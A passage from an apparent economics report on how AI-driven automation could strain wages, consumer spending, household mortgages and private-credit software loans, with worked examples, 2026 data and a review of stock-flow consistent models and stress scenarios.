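Owners might invest what they don't consume. If firms in the Kalecki example invested 30 instead of 20 when the labour share fell to 50%, profits would rise to 50 and output would stay at 100. But the firms would have to keep investing 30 every year, and buying existing shares or bonds would not count, because it only changes who owns them. Owners could also consume more. In the layoff example, if they spent on the firms' own products 35 cents of each dollar saved, they would replace $19,600 of the $28,000 in lost sales.

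Competition might also push firms to pass the savings on to customers. Suppose firms sell 100 units at $1 each, and automation cuts their wage bill from $60 to $50. If they lower the price to 90 cents, profits are still $40, and total spending of $90 still buys all 100 units, although the firms need fewer people to produce them. Workers' $50 buys about 56 units, down from 60. In their stress test, Meng and Chen list reasons why this might not be enough: companies may keep the savings as profit; households spend heavily on housing, health care and education, where AI may not cut costs much; and mortgage payments don't shrink when prices do.

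Lower interest rates would also help, as in Fornaro and Wolf's second case. But they work partly by getting households and firms to borrow more, so debt would replace some of the lost wage income. On Minsky's theory, this would make the economy sounder in the short run but more fragile later.

The most durable remedy would be new work for people to do. Economists call this reinstatement, and in the past it has roughly kept up with automation. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), the simulated labour share settles near 40% if no new tasks appear and near 60% if new tasks fully balance the automated ones. The amount of new work is an assumption in each case, not a forecast, and new occupations may not develop before loans fall due.

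### Pay and jobs in late 2026

Employee pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income, the total income from production in the country, in the third quarter of 2026. According to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026), 2026 is likely to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* also reports a record low, using a different measure.

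Pay can rise even as labour's share of income falls, if profits rise faster. Much of the decline in that share happened before AI. In their stress test, Meng and Chen put the fall since 1960 at about 19% and attribute it to globalisation, earlier automation and the growth of dominant firms.

Output has not fallen as it does in the Kalecki example. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) shows the economy growing at an annual rate of 4.3%, up from 2.2% in the previous quarter. The example holds investment constant, but investment has been booming in 2026.

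Employers do not seem to be laying off many people either. Weekly claims for unemployment benefits have dropped to their lowest in decades, according to International Business Times. But claims mostly exclude people who have not yet had a job, such as new graduates.

Studies disagree about how AI affects young workers' employment. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen find a 19% employment gap between 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI and their peers. Meng and Chen's November review of this research reports that the gap narrows after allowing for education and that part of it predates generative AI. Tucker finds a 12.4% fall among 22- to 24-year-olds and attributes up to a quarter of it to monetary policy. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard find that the decline is not concentrated in workplaces that encourage AI use. Baird and colleagues find a positive link between AI and entry-level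 hiring. Young workers in the exposed occupations also fell behind around the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009, so a weak job market may explain some of the pattern.

Most studies that compare more and less exposed occupations find no clear fall in employment, but they can easily miss one. In surveys between late 2024 and mid-2026, American workers reported using generative AI for about 4% to 6% of their working hours and saving 1.4% to 2.2% of their working hours as a result. Meng and Chen found that the employment data could not rule out the extreme case, in which employers turned all the saved time into fewer jobs. That would mean a loss of roughly 0.36 hours of work for each hour of AI use, and one of their main estimates allows for a loss of up to 0.39 hours. Even so, the extreme case would remove at most about $350 billion of yearly pay. The surveys may miss AI systems that run without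 a worker, so they could understate the total.

### Consumer spending

Real consumer spending grew at an annual rate of 3.8% in the third quarter of 2026, the same as in the second, according to TD Bank's *U.S. Consumer Spending Cools in September as Inflation Bites* (2026). A broader measure in Chinn (2026), *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”*, which adds private investment to consumption, grew at 5.8%, though a forecast for the fourth quarter was 2.9%.

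Real consumer spending then stalled, rising 0.1% in September and staying flat in October, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Personal Income and Outlays, October 2026* (2026). Growth in retail sales slowed from 0.8% to 0.2%, and ABC News' *Shoppers slowed spending in October with high prices leading to caution* (2026) cites prices and economic uncertainty. Real disposable income rose 0.5% in October, partly thanks to higher pay, so falling pay does not explain that month's pause in spending.

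Until then, households had kept spending partly by saving less. The saving rate fell through September, and in October it was 4.1% of disposable income, or about $1 trillion a year. In Kalecki's terms, saving less supported company profits. If households became nervous about their jobs and raised their saving rate by one percentage point, companies would lose about $240 billion a year in sales, and total profits would fall by the same amount unless investment, the government deficit or net exports rose enough to offset the loss.

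## Loans that depend on the work AI replaces

In the wage-loss case, the data centres' lenders are repaid, and repayment problems start with borrowers whose income depended on work that AI now does. Most of these borrowers are households. The rest are firms that sell something AI can replace, such as software companies and outsourcing firms, and the owners of the offices where displaced staff worked.

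### Household debt after a pay cut

American households owed $19.1 trillion at the end of September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Household Debt Sets $19.1 Trillion Record as Delinquencies Rise* (2026). The table combines balances at the end of 2025, from ABA Banking Journal's *New York Fed* (2026), with New York Fed figures on how much of each kind of debt had just become 90 days or more late.

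| Kind of debt | Owed | Newly 90 days late, yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mortgages | $13.17 trillion | 1.38% |
| Car loans | $1.67 trillion | 2.95% |
| Student loans | $1.66 trillion | 16.19% |
| Credit cards | $1.28 trillion | 7.13% |
| Home equity credit lines | $0.43 trillion | 1.24% |

The student-loan rate was 0.70% a year earlier. It jumped largely because missed payments began appearing again on borrowers' credit records, which had omitted them during and after the pandemic. The federal government owns most of those loans, so private lenders are far more exposed to mortgages than to student loans.

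Suppose a couple earns $150,000 a year and pays $45,000 on its debts, including $33,000 on the mortgage. Payments take a comfortable 30% of income. Then AI takes over the better-paid partner's work, and the couple's income falls to $90,000. The same payments now take 50%, about the most that mainstream mortgage lenders accept on a new loan. The 40% fall in income cuts the money left for taxes and everything else by 57%, from $105,000 to $45,000.

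The couple probably won't default right away. If they can live on $65,000 a year, including taxes, they will be $20,000 short each year, and $40,000 of savings would cover the gap for two years. During that time, the lender would see a borrower who pays on time.

Whether the couple can repay the loan by selling depends on the price of their house. A payment of $33,000 a year pays off $435,000 at 6.5% over thirty years. If the house is worth $550,000 and selling costs 6%, the couple can sell it, repay the loan and keep $82,000. If house prices have fallen 25%, a sale raises only $388,000 after costs, $47,000 less than the loan. The sale no longer covers the loan once prices have fallen by more than about 16%.

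Economists have long debated whether people default because they can't pay or because they owe more than the house is worth. *Negative Equity and Foreclosure* (Foote, Gerardi and Willen, 2008) examined Massachusetts in the early 1990s, when more than 100,000 homeowners owed more than their homes were worth. Fewer than 10% of them lost the home to foreclosure, so a low house price is rarely enough by itself. *Why Do Borrowers Default on Mortgages?* (Ganong and Noel, 2023) compared defaulters who owed more than the house was worth with defaulters who owed less. Those who owed less had no reason to walk away, so the drop in their income before default is a measure of hardship. The incomes of those who owed more had dropped almost as much. The paper attributes 70% of defaults in the group that owed more to events alone, such as job loss, 24% to such events combined with a low house price, and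 only 6% to the house price alone.

A household that has lost its income can miss payments even if it has home equity. But equity lets the household sell the home and repay the loan, so it largely determines whether the lender loses money.

### Why safe loans can fail together

A mortgage lender looks at an applicant's income, credit history and down payment, and it also relies on its borrowers defaulting for unrelated reasons, such as one falling ill and another getting divorced. If it has 1,000 mortgages, each with an independent 2% chance of default in a given year, it can expect about 20 defaults and will almost never see more than 35.

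Now suppose that in 19 years out of 20 only 1% of the borrowers default, but in the twentieth AI takes over an occupation that many of them share, and 21% default. The average is still 2%, but the lender has 210 defaults in the bad year. If it priced its loans using only the good years, it charged for a 1% default rate, half the true average.

Lenders have little experience of this kind of loss. In most recessions, well-paid workers are less likely than others to lose their jobs, and a lender can pause payments for six months for those who do, until they find similar work. A pause does not help the couple in the example if the new job pays too little. People in the same occupation also tend to live near each other, so many may try to sell their homes at once, and falling prices would then use up the equity that protects the lender.

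As a rough illustration, if ten million well-paid workers lost their jobs and their households owed $300,000 each, their debts would total $3 trillion. If borrowers defaulted on a quarter of that debt and lenders lost a quarter of the defaulted amount, the loss would be about $190 billion. That is more than the $60 billion to $140 billion that Hepp estimated for lenders to AI infrastructure in his severe case. But lenders would avoid most of that loss if house prices held up.

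### Software companies, outsourcing firms and offices

At the end of 2025, private-credit funds and similar lenders had over $500 billion of loans to companies that sell software by subscription, up from almost $8 billion in 2015, according to BIS's *Private credit's software lending meets AI disruption* (2026). The loans made up 19% of these lenders' direct lending. Lenders liked these companies because customers renewed every year and margins were high. *Financing the digital economy* (Doerr, 2026) describes private credit as lending against cash flows and intangible assets. If the cash flow stops, the lender can seize the borrower's code and customer list, but these are worth little if AI has made the product unnecessary.

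AI can hurt a software company even if its customers stay, because it makes software cheaper to write, which brings in competitors and shrinks margins (Avalos, Cornelli and Eren 2026, *AI disruption in private credit*). Suppose a company has revenue of $50 million and costs of $35 million, which leaves earnings of $15 million. Small borrowers that took out loans in 2021 or earlier typically owed 4.6 times their yearly earnings, according to Noto (2026), in *Private Credit Defaults Signal Growing Borrower Stress*. At that ratio, the company might owe about $70 million, and at 10% it would pay $7 million a year in interest. If revenue drops by 16% and costs stay the same, earnings only just cover the interest. After any further drop they don't, which makes the company a Ponzi borrower in Minsky's sense.

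Business development companies (BDCs), American funds that lend to small and mid-sized firms, give the clearest view of this lending because they have to publish their loans every quarter. They had lent about $115 billion to software firms, a fifth of all their loans. Around three quarters of that went to makers of productivity, workflow and similar tools, which AI can replace most directly. By late 2025, software firms paid about the same interest margin as other borrowers, so lenders were not charging them extra for the risk of AI. Avalos and colleagues suggest that BDCs may have picked only sound software firms, or that competition between lenders may have loosened their standards.

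One company's failure would also affect many funds. In 2015 less than 10% of BDCs' software lending went to firms with at least seven BDC lenders, but that share has since risen to about 60%.

Much less information is available about outsourcing firms. They belong to business services, the only sector that borrows more from BDCs than technology does, but that sector also includes many firms that AI may not affect. A company that answers phones or processes claims for other firms is probably more vulnerable than a software firm, because it sells the hours of work that AI replaces.

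Office loans would go bad more slowly. A tenant that has halved its staff keeps paying rent until its lease ends, and the owner runs into difficulty when it has to refinance a half-empty building. 樊 summarises the Federal Reserve's November readings, in which property prices had changed little after adjusting for inflation but refinancing remained a prominent risk.

### Software lending in 2026

Investors worried about software loans long before borrowers stopped paying. Between October 2025 and February 2026, software shares fell almost 30% and shares of business development companies (BDCs) fell about 10%. BDCs with large software holdings did about 5 percentage points worse than those with small ones. By 6 April, some listed BDCs traded about 20% below the reported value of their net assets, according to The Star's *Private credit stress raises systemic fears* (2026). For a fund that has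 borrowed a dollar for each dollar of shareholders' money, that price implies that its loans are worth about 10% less than it reports. If lenders recovered half of what they were owed on defaulted loans, a fifth of the loans would have to default to cause that loss. Investors also worried about competition and falling returns, so the discount reflects more than expected defaults.

Shareholders of a listed BDC can cash out only by selling their shares to someone else. Investors in a non-traded BDC ask the fund to buy back their shares, and most of these funds pay out no more than 5% of their value each quarter. In the second quarter of 2026, requests at ten such funds averaged 10.3% of shares, up from 9.7% in the first, according to Fitch figures in Chronograph's *Exploring AI’s Implications for Software Exposures in Direct Lending* (2026). On average, investors could therefore withdraw only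 about half of what they asked for. Blue Owl, Meta's partner at Hyperion, had already suspended quarterly withdrawals at one fund and sold $1.4 billion of loans by mid-March, TBPN Digest's *Private credit's AI exposure* (2026) reports. The Culled Criterion's *Semi-Liquid Private Credit Hits the Redemption Wall* describes Wharton research on 52 BDCs, which in the second quarter paid out more than they raised for the first time and left $10.7 billion of withdrawal requests unpaid.

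Withdrawal pressure eased in the autumn. KSL's *Private credit roundup* reports that withdrawal requests at Blue Owl's flagship non-traded fund fell again in the third quarter. In October, Fitch still called withdrawals significant (Kelly 2026, *Pace of investors selling nontraded BDCs slows but remains significant, says Fitch*). In November, the Fed found that funds were still limiting withdrawals and that more money was leaving the funds than coming in.

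Defaults rose during the year, but mostly outside software. Fitch's default rate for American private credit reached a record 6.3% in August (Noto, 2026, *Fed Rate Hike Squeezes an Already Stressed Private Credit Sector*). The rate was 9.9% in health care and 0.6% in software, the lowest of any sector (杨, *美国私募信贷违约率升至6.3%，再创新高，软件行业违约率却降至0.6%*). Fitch counts a borrower as in default if, under stress, it postpones its interest or gets more time to repay, so the low software figure includes such deals. The investment bank Houlihan Lokey, which counts differently, found that defaults rose from 0.8% of loan principal in the second quarter to 1.5% in the third. About 98% of that increase came from breaches of loan conditions rather than missed payments, and health care was again the worst sector.

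AI has not caused the defaults of 2026. The larger problem seems to be high interest rates on debt that borrowers took on to buy other companies. But it is too early to rule out AI-related defaults on software loans, because, as Avalos and colleagues note, a loss of revenue takes time to turn into a missed payment. In April a speaker on a Citi (2026) podcast expected the problems to unfold over quarters or years. New lending to software firms owned by private-equity funds had already declined by October, according to Vukelj (2026) in *Private Credit*, so some of these firms may struggle to refinance.

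A loss on software loans alone would be bearable. If a quarter of them defaulted and lenders recovered half, the loss would be about $63 billion, or 2.4% of all direct loans. Fed governor Lisa Cook said on 1 October that private credit did not seem to be increasing risks to the financial system for now, though she wanted more data (Volkova, 2026, *Fed's Cook downplays systemic risks posed by private credit*).

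### The Citrini scenario

In Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), household and software loans go bad together. The memo is written as a report from June 2028 looking back on a crash, and its preface calls it "a scenario, not a prediction". James Van Geelen, who founded Citrini, and Alap Shah, an AI entrepreneur, wrote it, according to Brady (2026). They published it on Sunday 22 February 2026, and it unsettled investors. Hybrid Horizons' *The 2028 Global Intelligence Dividend* (2026), a reply to the memo, reports that IBM's shares fell about 13% the next day. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggests that the memo partly caused that week's fall in the market.

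In the scenario, AI succeeds:

1. Companies use AI agents to replace well-paid office staff.
2. They spend the savings on more AI, which allows more layoffs.
3. Displaced workers spend less. Other companies' sales fall, and they also cut staff to protect their profits.
4. AI agents also take business from software, finance and property firms. Loans to software companies start to fail, including one to Zendesk, a maker of customer-service software, in September 2027.
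5. Investors begin to doubt the mortgages of well-paid households. In June 2028 unemployment is 10.2%, and the S&P 500 share index is 38% below its peak of October 2026.

Van Geelen and Shah called the result "ghost GDP", meaning output that appears in the national accounts but no longer provides income to the people who used to earn it. In the mortgage crisis they described, the loans were good when they were made and the borrowers' prospects worsened later, whereas many loans in the 2008 crisis were bad from the start.

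The trading firm Citadel Securities published a rebuttal within days, according to Lichtenberg (2026), *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*. The firm pointed out that job adverts for software engineers were rising. It also argued that computing costs would slow the layoffs, because if every company tried to automate at once, chip time would become expensive and people would be cheaper for many tasks. The high cost of Anthropic's short-term compute in the third quarter gives this some support, though the shortage lasts only until new data centres open. Others disputed the steps in the argument that concern credit. JPMorgan and UBS described the threat to software loans as a reset of one sector rather than a danger to the whole system, according to TBPN Digest. In UBS's severe scenario, however, private-credit defaults still reached 13%, according to GMT8 Press' *AI Disruption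 Rekindles Credit Risk Fears*.

Ghost GDP also has an accounting problem. Because GDP equals total spending, it can keep rising while consumers cut back only if other spending rises by more than consumption falls. In the memo, that other spending is on AI, so the scenario depends on an AI investment boom that continues while AI companies' customers lose sales.

The timetable is also very short. If unemployment started at 4.4%, a rise to 10.2% would put about ten million more people out of work in a little over two years. For that to happen, new work, lower interest rates and government support would all have to fail to keep up with the job losses.

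### The PDI stress scenarios

*Modeling ghost GDP*, a working paper from the Predistribution Initiative (PDI), tries to quantify such a crisis. Its four scenarios run from Light to Aggressive, with unemployment at 4.4%, 10%, 15% and 20%. In Light, there is no net job loss, but about 16 million workers move into insecure gig work and total wages fall by $160 billion.

| | Light | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
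| Unemployment | 4.4% | 20% |
| Fall in GDP | 1.0% | 11.5% |
| Household loans in default | $133–153 billion | $731–963 billion |
| Corporate debt in default | $283 billion | $920 billion–$1.1 trillion |
| Fall in value of corporate bonds | $795 billion | $2.5–3.8 trillion |
| Fall in value of shares | $13.6–17.2 trillion | $57.4–66 trillion |
| Total at risk | $15–18 trillion | $62–72 trillion |

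The totals match the sum of the four rows above them. They measure how much less loans, bonds and shares would be worth, not how much lenders would lose. Falling share prices make up more than 90% of both totals. The loans in default come to about $0.4 trillion in Light and $1.7 trillion to $2.1 trillion in Aggressive, and lenders would recover part of that. The totals rightly exclude the paper's estimates of losses for pension savers and insurers, because those losses are largely on the same shares and bonds.

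The share-price assumption is hard to accept. In the Light scenario, shareholders lose at least $85 for every dollar that workers lose in yearly pay, even though employers save that dollar. The paper's benchmark is the 2008 financial crisis, when share prices fell by more than half while output fell by about 4%. But banks were failing then, so applying similar proportions to a fall in wages assumes the financial crisis that the scenarios are supposed to test for.

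If anything, the household figures look too low. Defaults in Aggressive are 4% to 5% of household debt. Almost 12% of household debt was delinquent in late 2009, when unemployment was about 10%, although delinquent debt includes loans that are only a month late.

PDI attaches no probabilities to its scenarios. Each one shows what would follow if its assumptions about jobs and prices came true. The paper uses the scenarios to argue for giving workers shares in companies before AI displaces them.

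### Household finances in late 2026

Households were in fairly good shape in the Fed's November readings. Their debt was still shrinking relative to GDP and was below its historical median, most homeowners had a lot of equity, and households could generally keep up with their payments. But late payments on car loans were far above their median. In May, the Fed had also found some distress among recent homebuyers with small down payments and among borrowers with mortgages backed by the Federal Housing Administration or the Department of Veterans Affairs.

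More families are struggling with debt than the delinquency rate suggests. In the Fed's 2025 survey of household finances, 19.6% of families had made late payments, up from 12.2% three years earlier, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The Federal Reserve Counted America's Wealth and Found a Fifth of Families* (2026). But only 5% of household debt was delinquent at the end of September 2026, probably because families who fall behind tend to owe less.

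Wage losses from AI would mostly threaten a different group of borrowers, including many with strong credit histories. The Fed is reassured that people with strong credit histories owe most of the debt, but those histories show how people paid while they had a salary. A programmer who has never missed a payment might still be unable to pay after losing their job.

Home equity is better evidence that a loan is safe, because it does not depend on the owner's job. Someone who owes $250,000 on a $500,000 house could sell it after a 40% fall in prices and still repay the loan. Someone who bought the same house last year with 5% down could not repay the loan from a sale even at today's price, after selling costs. The government insures or guarantees many loans with small down payments, so taxpayers would bear much of the losses on them.

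## Stock-flow consistent models of automation and debt

When a laid-off worker borrows to maintain the household's spending, shops keep their sales and a bank gains a loan, so the lost wages may do no visible harm until the borrowing stops. Estimates that start from an unemployment rate and count the loans likely to fail miss this period of borrowing. Stock-flow consistent models can track it because they record a payer and a receiver for every payment and a holder for every debt.

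Stock-flow consistent models track both stocks, which are amounts at one moment, such as a debt, and flows, which are amounts over a period, such as a year's wages. The economists Wynne Godley and Marc Lavoie set out the method in their textbook *Monetary Economics* (2007). Each model has a balance-sheet matrix, which lists what every group owns and owes, and a transactions matrix, which lists what every group pays and receives. The rows of the transactions matrix sum to zero because one group's payment is another's receipt. Its columns sum to zero because a group that spends more than its income must borrow or draw on its savings. Each model also needs behavioural rules for spending, lending and investment, because the accounting does not determine them.

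Ruggeri, Pariboni and Yajima (2025) explain in *A Stock-Flow Consistent Model of Emulation, Debt, and Personal Income Inequality* that a single purchase makes four entries. If a household buys a $50 coat, the household's spending rises by $50, the shop's sales rise by $50, the household's bank balance falls by $50, and the shop's bank balance rises by $50.

### A small economy on paper

Suppose an economy consists of workers, owners, firms and banks, with no government or foreign trade. All amounts are in billions of dollars. Firms have machines worth 2,000, owners hold all the firms' shares, and nobody has loans or deposits yet. Everyone follows simple rules:

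1. Firms produce whatever people order. They spend 200 a year on replacing worn-out machines, pay for it out of profits, and pay the remaining profits to owners.
2. Workers spend 600 a year and borrow whatever their wages do not cover.
3. Owners spend 200 a year and deposit the rest of their income.
4. Banks lend workers as much as they ask for. They charge 10% a year on the debt outstanding at the start of the year and pass all of that interest on to depositors.

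At the start, the labour share is 60%. Workers spend 600, firms spend 200 on new machines and owners spend 200, so output is 1,000, wages are 600 and profits are 400. Firms keep 200 of the profits to buy the machines and pay the other 200 to the owners.

In year 1, automation cuts the labour share to 55%. Wages fall to 550, and workers borrow 50 to keep spending 600. Output stays at 1,000. Profits rise to 450, so owners receive 250, spend 200 and deposit 50.

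In year 2, the labour share falls to 50%. Workers earn 500, owe 5 in interest and still spend 600, so they borrow another 105. In the transactions matrix for that year, a plus marks money coming in and a minus marks money going out.

| Year 2 | Workers | Owners | Firms: sales and costs | Firms: investment | Banks | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption | −600 | −200 | +800 | | | 0 |
| Investment | | | +200 | −200 | | 0 |
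| Wages | +500 | | −500 | | | 0 |
| Profits | | +300 | −500 | +200 | | 0 |
| Interest on loans | −5 | | | | +5 | 0 |
| Interest on deposits | | +5 | | | −5 | 0 |
| New loans | +105 | | | | −105 | 0 |
| New deposits | | −105 | | | +105 | 0 |
| Sum | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The balance-sheet matrix includes the year's new loans and deposits along with those from year 1, with assets entered as positive and liabilities as negative.

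| End of year 2 | Workers | Owners | Firms | Banks | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | | | +2,000 | | +2,000 |
| Shares | | +2,000 | −2,000 | | 0 |
| Loans | −155 | | | +155 | 0 |
| Deposits | | +155 | | −155 | 0 |
| Net worth | −155 | +2,155 | 0 | 0 | +2,000 |

Loans, deposits and shares cancel out across the economy, because each is somebody's asset and somebody else's liability. Only the machines are left.

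In year 3, the labour share falls to 45% and workers borrow 165.5. In year 4, the labour share stays at 45%, but banks refuse new loans and require only interest on existing ones.

| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour share | 60% | 55% | 50% | 45% | 45% |
| Workers' consumption | 600 | 600 | 600 | 600 | 269 |
| Owners' consumption | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
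| Investment | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Output | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 669 |
| Wages | 600 | 550 | 500 | 450 | 301.05 |
| Interest paid by workers | 0 | 0 | 5 | 15.5 | 32.05 |
| New loans to workers | 0 | 50 | 105 | 165.5 | 0 |
| Workers' debt at year end | 0 | 50 | 155 | 320.5 | 320.5 |
| Profits | 400 | 450 | 500 | 550 | 367.95 |
| Profits paid to owners | 200 | 250 | 300 | 350 | 167.95 |
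| Interest received by owners | 0 | 0 | 5 | 15.5 | 32.05 |
| Owners' new deposits | 0 | 50 | 105 | 165.5 | 0 |
| Owners' deposits at year end | 0 | 50 | 155 | 320.5 | 320.5 |

For three years the economy looks healthy. Output is steady and profits rise by more than a third, as Kalecki's identity implies when workers spend more than they earn. Each year owners save exactly as much as workers borrow, and by the end of year 3 workers owe 71% of a year's wages.

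In year 4, workers can spend only their wages minus 32.05 of interest. If output is Y, then:

Y = (0.45Y − 32.05) + 200 + 200

So 0.55Y = 367.95, and Y = 669. Output falls by a third even though automation does not advance that year, and profits end up lower than before automation began. Workers borrow nothing more, but their debt rises from 71% to 106% of their wages because their wages have fallen.

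If workers had never borrowed, output would have fallen sooner but by less, to 889 in year 1, 800 in year 2 and 727 in year 3. The further drop from 727 to 669 comes entirely from interest payments, which move money from workers, who would have spent it, to owners, who by assumption do not increase their spending.

If AI companies borrow 100 to build data centres in year 4, when workers can no longer borrow, output is 467.95 ÷ 0.55, or about 851, instead of 669. Wages are 383, and the owners' deposits grow by the 100 that the AI companies borrowed. Some of the wages that service the workers' loans now come from construction. If lenders then lost confidence in data centres and stopped funding them, output would drop back to 669, and lenders to households would suffer from a decision about other borrowers. The revenue-shortfall case could therefore cause much of the damage of the wage-loss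 case, even if AI had stopped replacing workers.

### Technological unemployment with unequal workers

The workers in this small economy are all alike, but in reality some workers borrow while others save. *Income inequality and macroeconomic instability* (Carvalho and Di Guilmi, 2014) presents a stock-flow consistent model with workers on different wages, managers who receive profits, firms, and a financial sector. Each worker's spending depends on their wage, their wealth, and how far their wage is below or above the median, because people on low pay try to live more like those in the middle.

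Suppose, using invented percentages, that workers spend 90% of their wage, plus 20% of any shortfall from the median wage of $50,000 or minus 20% of any excess over it. A worker with no savings who earns $30,000 spends $27,000 + $4,000 = $31,000 and has to borrow $1,000. One who earns $100,000 spends $90,000 − $10,000 = $80,000 and saves $20,000. Firms set prices as a mark-up on labour costs, so the mark-up determines the labour share. A mark-up of 67% gives workers 60% of output, and a mark-up of 100% gives them half.

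In that model, a higher minimum wage or a narrower spread of wages raises total spending and makes household debt more sustainable. A higher interest rate on loans does the reverse. But the model holds output per worker constant, so no one in it loses a job to technology.

*Technological unemployment and income inequality* (Carvalho and Di Guilmi, 2019) uses an agent-based model, a computer simulation of many separate people who each follow rules. In the model, technology steadily reduces the labour that production needs, and the government pays unemployment benefits. In the simulations, technological unemployment can destabilise the economy. When a larger share of income goes to profits, inequality does more harm to growth and makes the business cycle worse. Unemployment benefits do more than anything else to reduce income inequality. Carvalho and Di Guilmi also varied taxes and redistribution,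 and found that how well a policy works depends strongly on behaviour and institutions.

Several of the model's assumptions favour these results. The economy always has idle capacity, so output depends on spending, and being able to produce more never makes the economy richer by itself. Unemployed workers follow the same spending rule as employed ones, so an unemployed worker may spend more than an employed one and go further into debt. In place of default, existing debt gradually reduces the borrower's spending. The government can borrow without limit. In the worst runs, the economy collapses before public debt gets out of control, and Carvalho and Di Guilmi expect that a limit on public debt would make the collapse happen sooner.

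*Technological unemployment and income inequality* covers part of the wage-loss case. It does not cover the revenue-shortfall case, because the firms in its model cannot borrow. It also leaves out the cost of innovation, although lenders to data centres are mostly financing the cost of AI.

D'Alessandro, Distefano and colleagues (2023) simulate rapid labour-saving technical change in a more detailed stock-flow model estimated for France and compare three policy responses: a basic income, a job guarantee, and shorter working hours for the same pay.

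### Household borrowing before 2008

Ruggeri and colleagues argue that debt explains why spending inequality among Americans rose less than income inequality in the decades before the 2008 crisis. The poorest fifth of American households receives about 5% of disposable income, spends more than twice what it receives, and owes a little under 120% of its annual income. The model splits households into fifths. Every fifth except the richest tries to keep up with the spending of the one just above it, and banks lend whatever this requires.

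They ran the model for 100 periods under three changes and compared each run with a baseline:

- The poorest fifth wants to spend more, for good. Its debt rises 6% above the baseline and later settles at 4% above. Output rises and the other fifths earn more, but the poorest fifth's own income jumps, falls below the baseline and recovers only near the end.
- The lower four fifths start to imitate the fifth above. Output rises by more, and the poorest fifth again builds up the most debt.
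- The middle fifth wants to spend more. Output gains more than in the first run, while the middle fifth's debt climbs to as much as 80% above the baseline.

Wages make up a smaller share of income in all three runs, partly because borrowers pay interest to richer households. Ruggeri and colleagues compare the process to predators and prey because new borrowing raises income and the accumulated debt then reduces it.

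The model explains how households became fragile before 2008, but not the crash, since its banks never stop lending and its borrowers never default. Its shocks also differ from anything AI would cause. Households in the model borrow because they want to spend more, whereas a programmer who loses a job borrows to avoid spending less. The model also leaves out technical progress, so it supports only one step in the wage-loss case, that household debt eventually holds down spending.

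### Unemployment without balance sheets

Occhipinti, Hynes and colleagues (2024) model AI and unemployment directly in *In the Shadow of Smith's Invisible Hand*, using Australian data. Their system dynamics model tracks four stocks, which change through inflows and outflows: the population, the number of people who are unemployed or underemployed, the rate at which people enter that group, and the amount of capital per unit of labour. The model has no banks, loans or balance sheets, so it is not stock-flow consistent.

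Capital per unit of labour grew 1.8% a year from 1995 to 2023. Occhipinti and colleagues raised that rate to 4%, 7% and 10% to represent the spread of AI, and compared the results in 2050 with a continuation of the old trend. The table gives the median of 200 runs for each scenario.

| Yearly growth in capital per unit of labour | Rise in people with no work or too little | Fall in disposable income per head | Fall in purchasing power per head |
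|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 37% | 13% | 8% |
| 7% | 98% | 26% | 21% |
| 10% | 137% | 32% | 28% |

Purchasing power falls by less than income because AI makes some things cheaper. If half of what people buy gets 20% cheaper, the same money buys 11% more. At 4% growth, the range of results for purchasing power barely includes zero change.

Occhipinti and colleagues also modelled a case in which capital per unit of labour grows 11% a year, which they equate with AI replacing a quarter of current work. They estimated that new jobs would have to appear at least 10.8 times as fast as they do now to keep purchasing power from falling below its old trend over 20 years.

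A transactions matrix would have exposed a gap in this calculation. The model calculates national income mainly from the number of people employed, and it accounts for benefits and investment income with a fixed scaling factor. When AI takes over a job, the model removes the wage but doesn't add the resulting profit to anyone's income. In the small economy, by contrast, the 50 that workers lost in year 1 became 50 of extra income for owners. The model therefore exaggerates the fall in average income. Its error in estimating the fall in spending is smaller, because owners spend less of each extra dollar than workers do.

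### The Levy Institute's AI bust

The Levy Institute uses a stock-flow consistent model of the whole US economy for regular forecasts. In October 2025, Papadimitriou, Yajima and Zezza noted in *The US Economy Amid Rising Global Uncertainty* that the AI boom differed from the 1990s bubble because companies' net liabilities were not rising. They expected growth of 1.9% in both 2025 and 2026 and 2.4% in 2027, and tested more public spending on infrastructure in an alternative scenario.

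Nine months later, the same team tested an AI bust in *Economic Prospects for the United States* (Papadimitriou, Yajima and Zezza, 2026). In the baseline projection, households and firms keep their debts at their present high levels. In the stress test, private spending follows its 2007–2009 path from the third quarter of 2026, and share prices fall as far as they did in 2007–2009. Government policy and interest rates stay as in the baseline.

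| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth, baseline | 1.95% | 2.27% | 2.26% |
| Growth, stress test | 1.63% | −0.99% | −0.61% |
| Government deficit, stress test | 9.67% of GDP | 10.93% | 11.41% |
| Government debt, stress test | 128% of GDP | 136% | 145% |

In the stress test, growth and contraction offset each other, so the economy in 2028 is almost exactly the size it was in 2025 and about 6% smaller than in the baseline.

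Papadimitriou and colleagues assumed the fall in private spending, so their test cannot show that an AI bust would cause one. The assumed fall also includes the effects of 2008's bank failures and falling house prices, though an AI bust might not have similar effects. They present the test as an illustration of how such a shock would spread through the economy, not as the most likely path. The slump did not begin on the date they assumed, since the Bureau of Economic Analysis estimates that the economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026.

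The model calculates the government's deficit and debt rather than assuming them. Tax revenue falls and benefit payments rise, so the 2028 deficit is larger than in the baseline by 2.8% of GDP, without any action by Congress. Government debt ends almost 12 percentage points of GDP higher. Papadimitriou and colleagues stress that the recession causes the deficit, and they worry about what happens if investors then demand higher interest rates, or if the Federal Reserve raises rates and sells bonds to fight inflation. The deficits also support private incomes in the slump. The small economy has no government to do that, which is one reason its output falls so much further.

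### What the accounting settles and what it leaves open

None of these models puts job automation, household debt and the debt behind AI data centres together.

| Model | Fully stock-flow consistent | Automation of jobs | Household debt | AI debt |
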